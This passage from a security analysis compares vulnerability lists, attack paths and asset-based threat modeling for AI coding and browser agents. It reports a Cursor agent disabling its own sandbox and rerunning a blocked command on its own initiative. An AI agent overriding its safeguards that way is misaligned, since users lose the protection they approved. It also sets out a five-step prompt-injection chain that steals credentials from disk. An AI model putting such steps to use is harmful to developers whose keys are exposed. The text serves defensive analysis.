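Forever's method was close to a list, with three rules and five products. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also found familiar problems in browsers with AI agents. Its attacks resembled cross-site scripting, in which one website runs code in another, and cross-site request forgery, in which one website sends another requests in the user's name. Security teams have dealt with such flaws for decades, so old checklists are a good place to start.

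In Copilot, a page could display GitHub's address above a fake login form because the program checked only that the text looked like a web address. Describing an attack path would add little to a vulnerability record here, because one component had failed and its owner could fix it.

The Cursor case is less simple. A page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless button, and the user only had to press one key to approve it. Cursor's sandbox stopped the first attempt, but the agent then disabled the sandbox and ran the command a second time, although nothing on the page had told it to. A list of vulnerabilities could include the hidden command. To predict the second attempt, an analyst using either a list or attack paths would have had to ask whether the agent could switch off its own sandbox.

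#### The report that two vendors declined

The attack on VS Code and Claude Desktop works like this:

1. A developer opens a project that looks like a financial report and marks it as trusted.
2. The developer asks the assistant to set up the project according to its README.
3. The assistant shows a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicks it.
4. The page starts a web worker, which is a script that runs in the background. The program restricts the page to the project folder but doesn't apply this restriction to the worker.
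5. The worker reads files elsewhere on the disk, such as login keys for servers and cloud services, and sends them to the attacker.

Codex had no folder restriction at all, so the attacker didn't need to get around one.

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because of Workspace Trust, the prompt in which the developer agrees to trust the project. They presumably reasoned that a trusted project is already allowed to run its own code, which could read the same files, so the attacker gains nothing new after step 1. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an AI coding tool is unusable without this trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

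Weizman's reply shows that the condition is easy to meet, but it doesn't fully answer the argument that trust already gives the project full access. A better answer is that the worker bypasses a restriction the vendors set themselves, since VS Code and Claude Desktop limit local pages to the project folder. That restriction would have no purpose if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk. Anthropic's decisions also suggest that the case was close. It declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later, apparently about the same problem.

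The two methods would record different parts of this attack:

| Part of the attack | List of vulnerabilities | Attack path |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trusts the project | A reason to reject the report, or a condition for the attack | A precondition that most users probably meet |
| The assistant shows the link | Nothing, since this is a normal function | A step |
| The worker reads outside the folder | A flaw, if the vendor accepts that there is a boundary | The escalation action |
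| The worker sends the files out | Probably nothing | The exit channel |
| The stolen keys open other systems | Partly reflected in the severity score | Part of the blast radius |

A company that relied only on vendors' lists would have had no entry for VS Code, because Microsoft didn't recognise a vulnerability. With an attack path, the company could record the danger without Microsoft's agreement and act on it, for example by stopping developers from keeping cloud keys on the same machine as VS Code. The attack path can't be used to decide whether Microsoft owes its customers a fix, because that depends on what Microsoft promises in the trust prompt, which is a product decision.

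Vendors can misjudge reports in other ways. AI Central writes that LayerX reported how a link could make Perplexity's browser agent leak data from connected services, and that Perplexity first classified the report as having no security impact.

### Starting from the assets

A third approach starts with the valuable parts of an AI system, rather than its flaws or the attacker's route. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (May 2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid ask what an attacker could do to each of these parts.

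They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for testing a model, the results of those tests, and hyperparameters (the settings for designing and training a model). An attacker can have nine capabilities over an asset: four degrees of reading it, four degrees of changing it, and withholding it from others.

The most useful of these for prompt injection is "contribute", which means adding something to an asset without being able to read it. Suppose an attacker controls the description of one tool. The attacker can change that description freely but can't see the user's request or the rest of the context window. The attacker can therefore only "contribute" to the input as a whole, which is enough for an injection.

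The analysis has two phases:

1. The team goes through its known vulnerabilities and writes down which capability each one would give an attacker over which asset. For components from outside, such as a model trained by another company, it writes down what it assumes and why.
2. The team compares these capabilities with a library of known attacks, each described by the capabilities it requires. An attack is relevant if the attacker could meet all its requirements.

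To plant and use a backdoor in an image filter, an attacker must contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to the images that the filter checks. If the company's system allows only the first, the backdoor is useless.

This method has an advantage over both lists and paths because the team can reuse the first phase whenever researchers discover a new attack. It also lets a hardware specialist report that a fault could change a model's parameters without having to know which attacks would follow. Like path analysis, it can lead to a defence in a different part of the system from the flaw. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could compare the model's result with readings from a laser sensor, which may cost less than retraining the model.

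The method doesn't record the order of events. Its published procedure also checks each requirement separately, so the team has to make sure that a single attacker could meet them all. For example, an employee who can change the training data and a stranger who can submit images can't carry out a backdoor attack unless they work together. The paper does give a sequence when it explains an attack on an invented programming agent. It lists the assets involved, then describes in five steps how the agent ends up installing a malicious package.

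The eight types also cover only AI assets. They do not include the keys that Forever's attack stole from a developer's disk, so a team would still need its conventional list of valuable data. The researchers worked through the examples themselves and did not measure how many threats a team finds with their method. They describe it as a complement to existing frameworks, and the examples do not support a stronger claim.

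### One finding with two records

The same flaw can have a vulnerability record and be a step in an attack path. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt two of their attack chains from CVE entries. One entry, CVE-2025-55284, describes a flaw that lets data leave in DNS requests. In their reconstruction, both agent programs copied a value from a file into a DNS name as the notes instructed, and this was how the chain sent data out.

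The gap in VS Code's folder restriction could have two linked entries in the same way:

| | Vulnerability record | Place on the attack path |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A background script can read outside the project folder | Step 4, the escalation action |
| Before it | The user has to open a local page | Trusted project, link from the assistant, click |
| After it | Exposure of the user's files | Stolen keys, then access to servers and cloud accounts |
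| Who acts | Microsoft | Microsoft, and the company that stores keys on the machine |
| Remedy | Apply the folder restriction to background scripts | The same, or keep the keys elsewhere, or block the page's outgoing requests |
| Test | A harmless script tries to read a file outside the folder | A harmless project tries the whole sequence with a fake key |

Microsoft's developers can learn what to repair from the vulnerability record. If they don't repair it, a customer can use the path entry to decide what to do and how urgently to do it. A developer whose disk contains no keys has much less to lose than one who can log in to the company's production servers.

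The entries may also close at different times. Microsoft can close the vulnerability record once a fix to the restriction passes the test. A customer who suspects someone has already used the attack would have to keep the path entry open until it has replaced every key that was on the disk.
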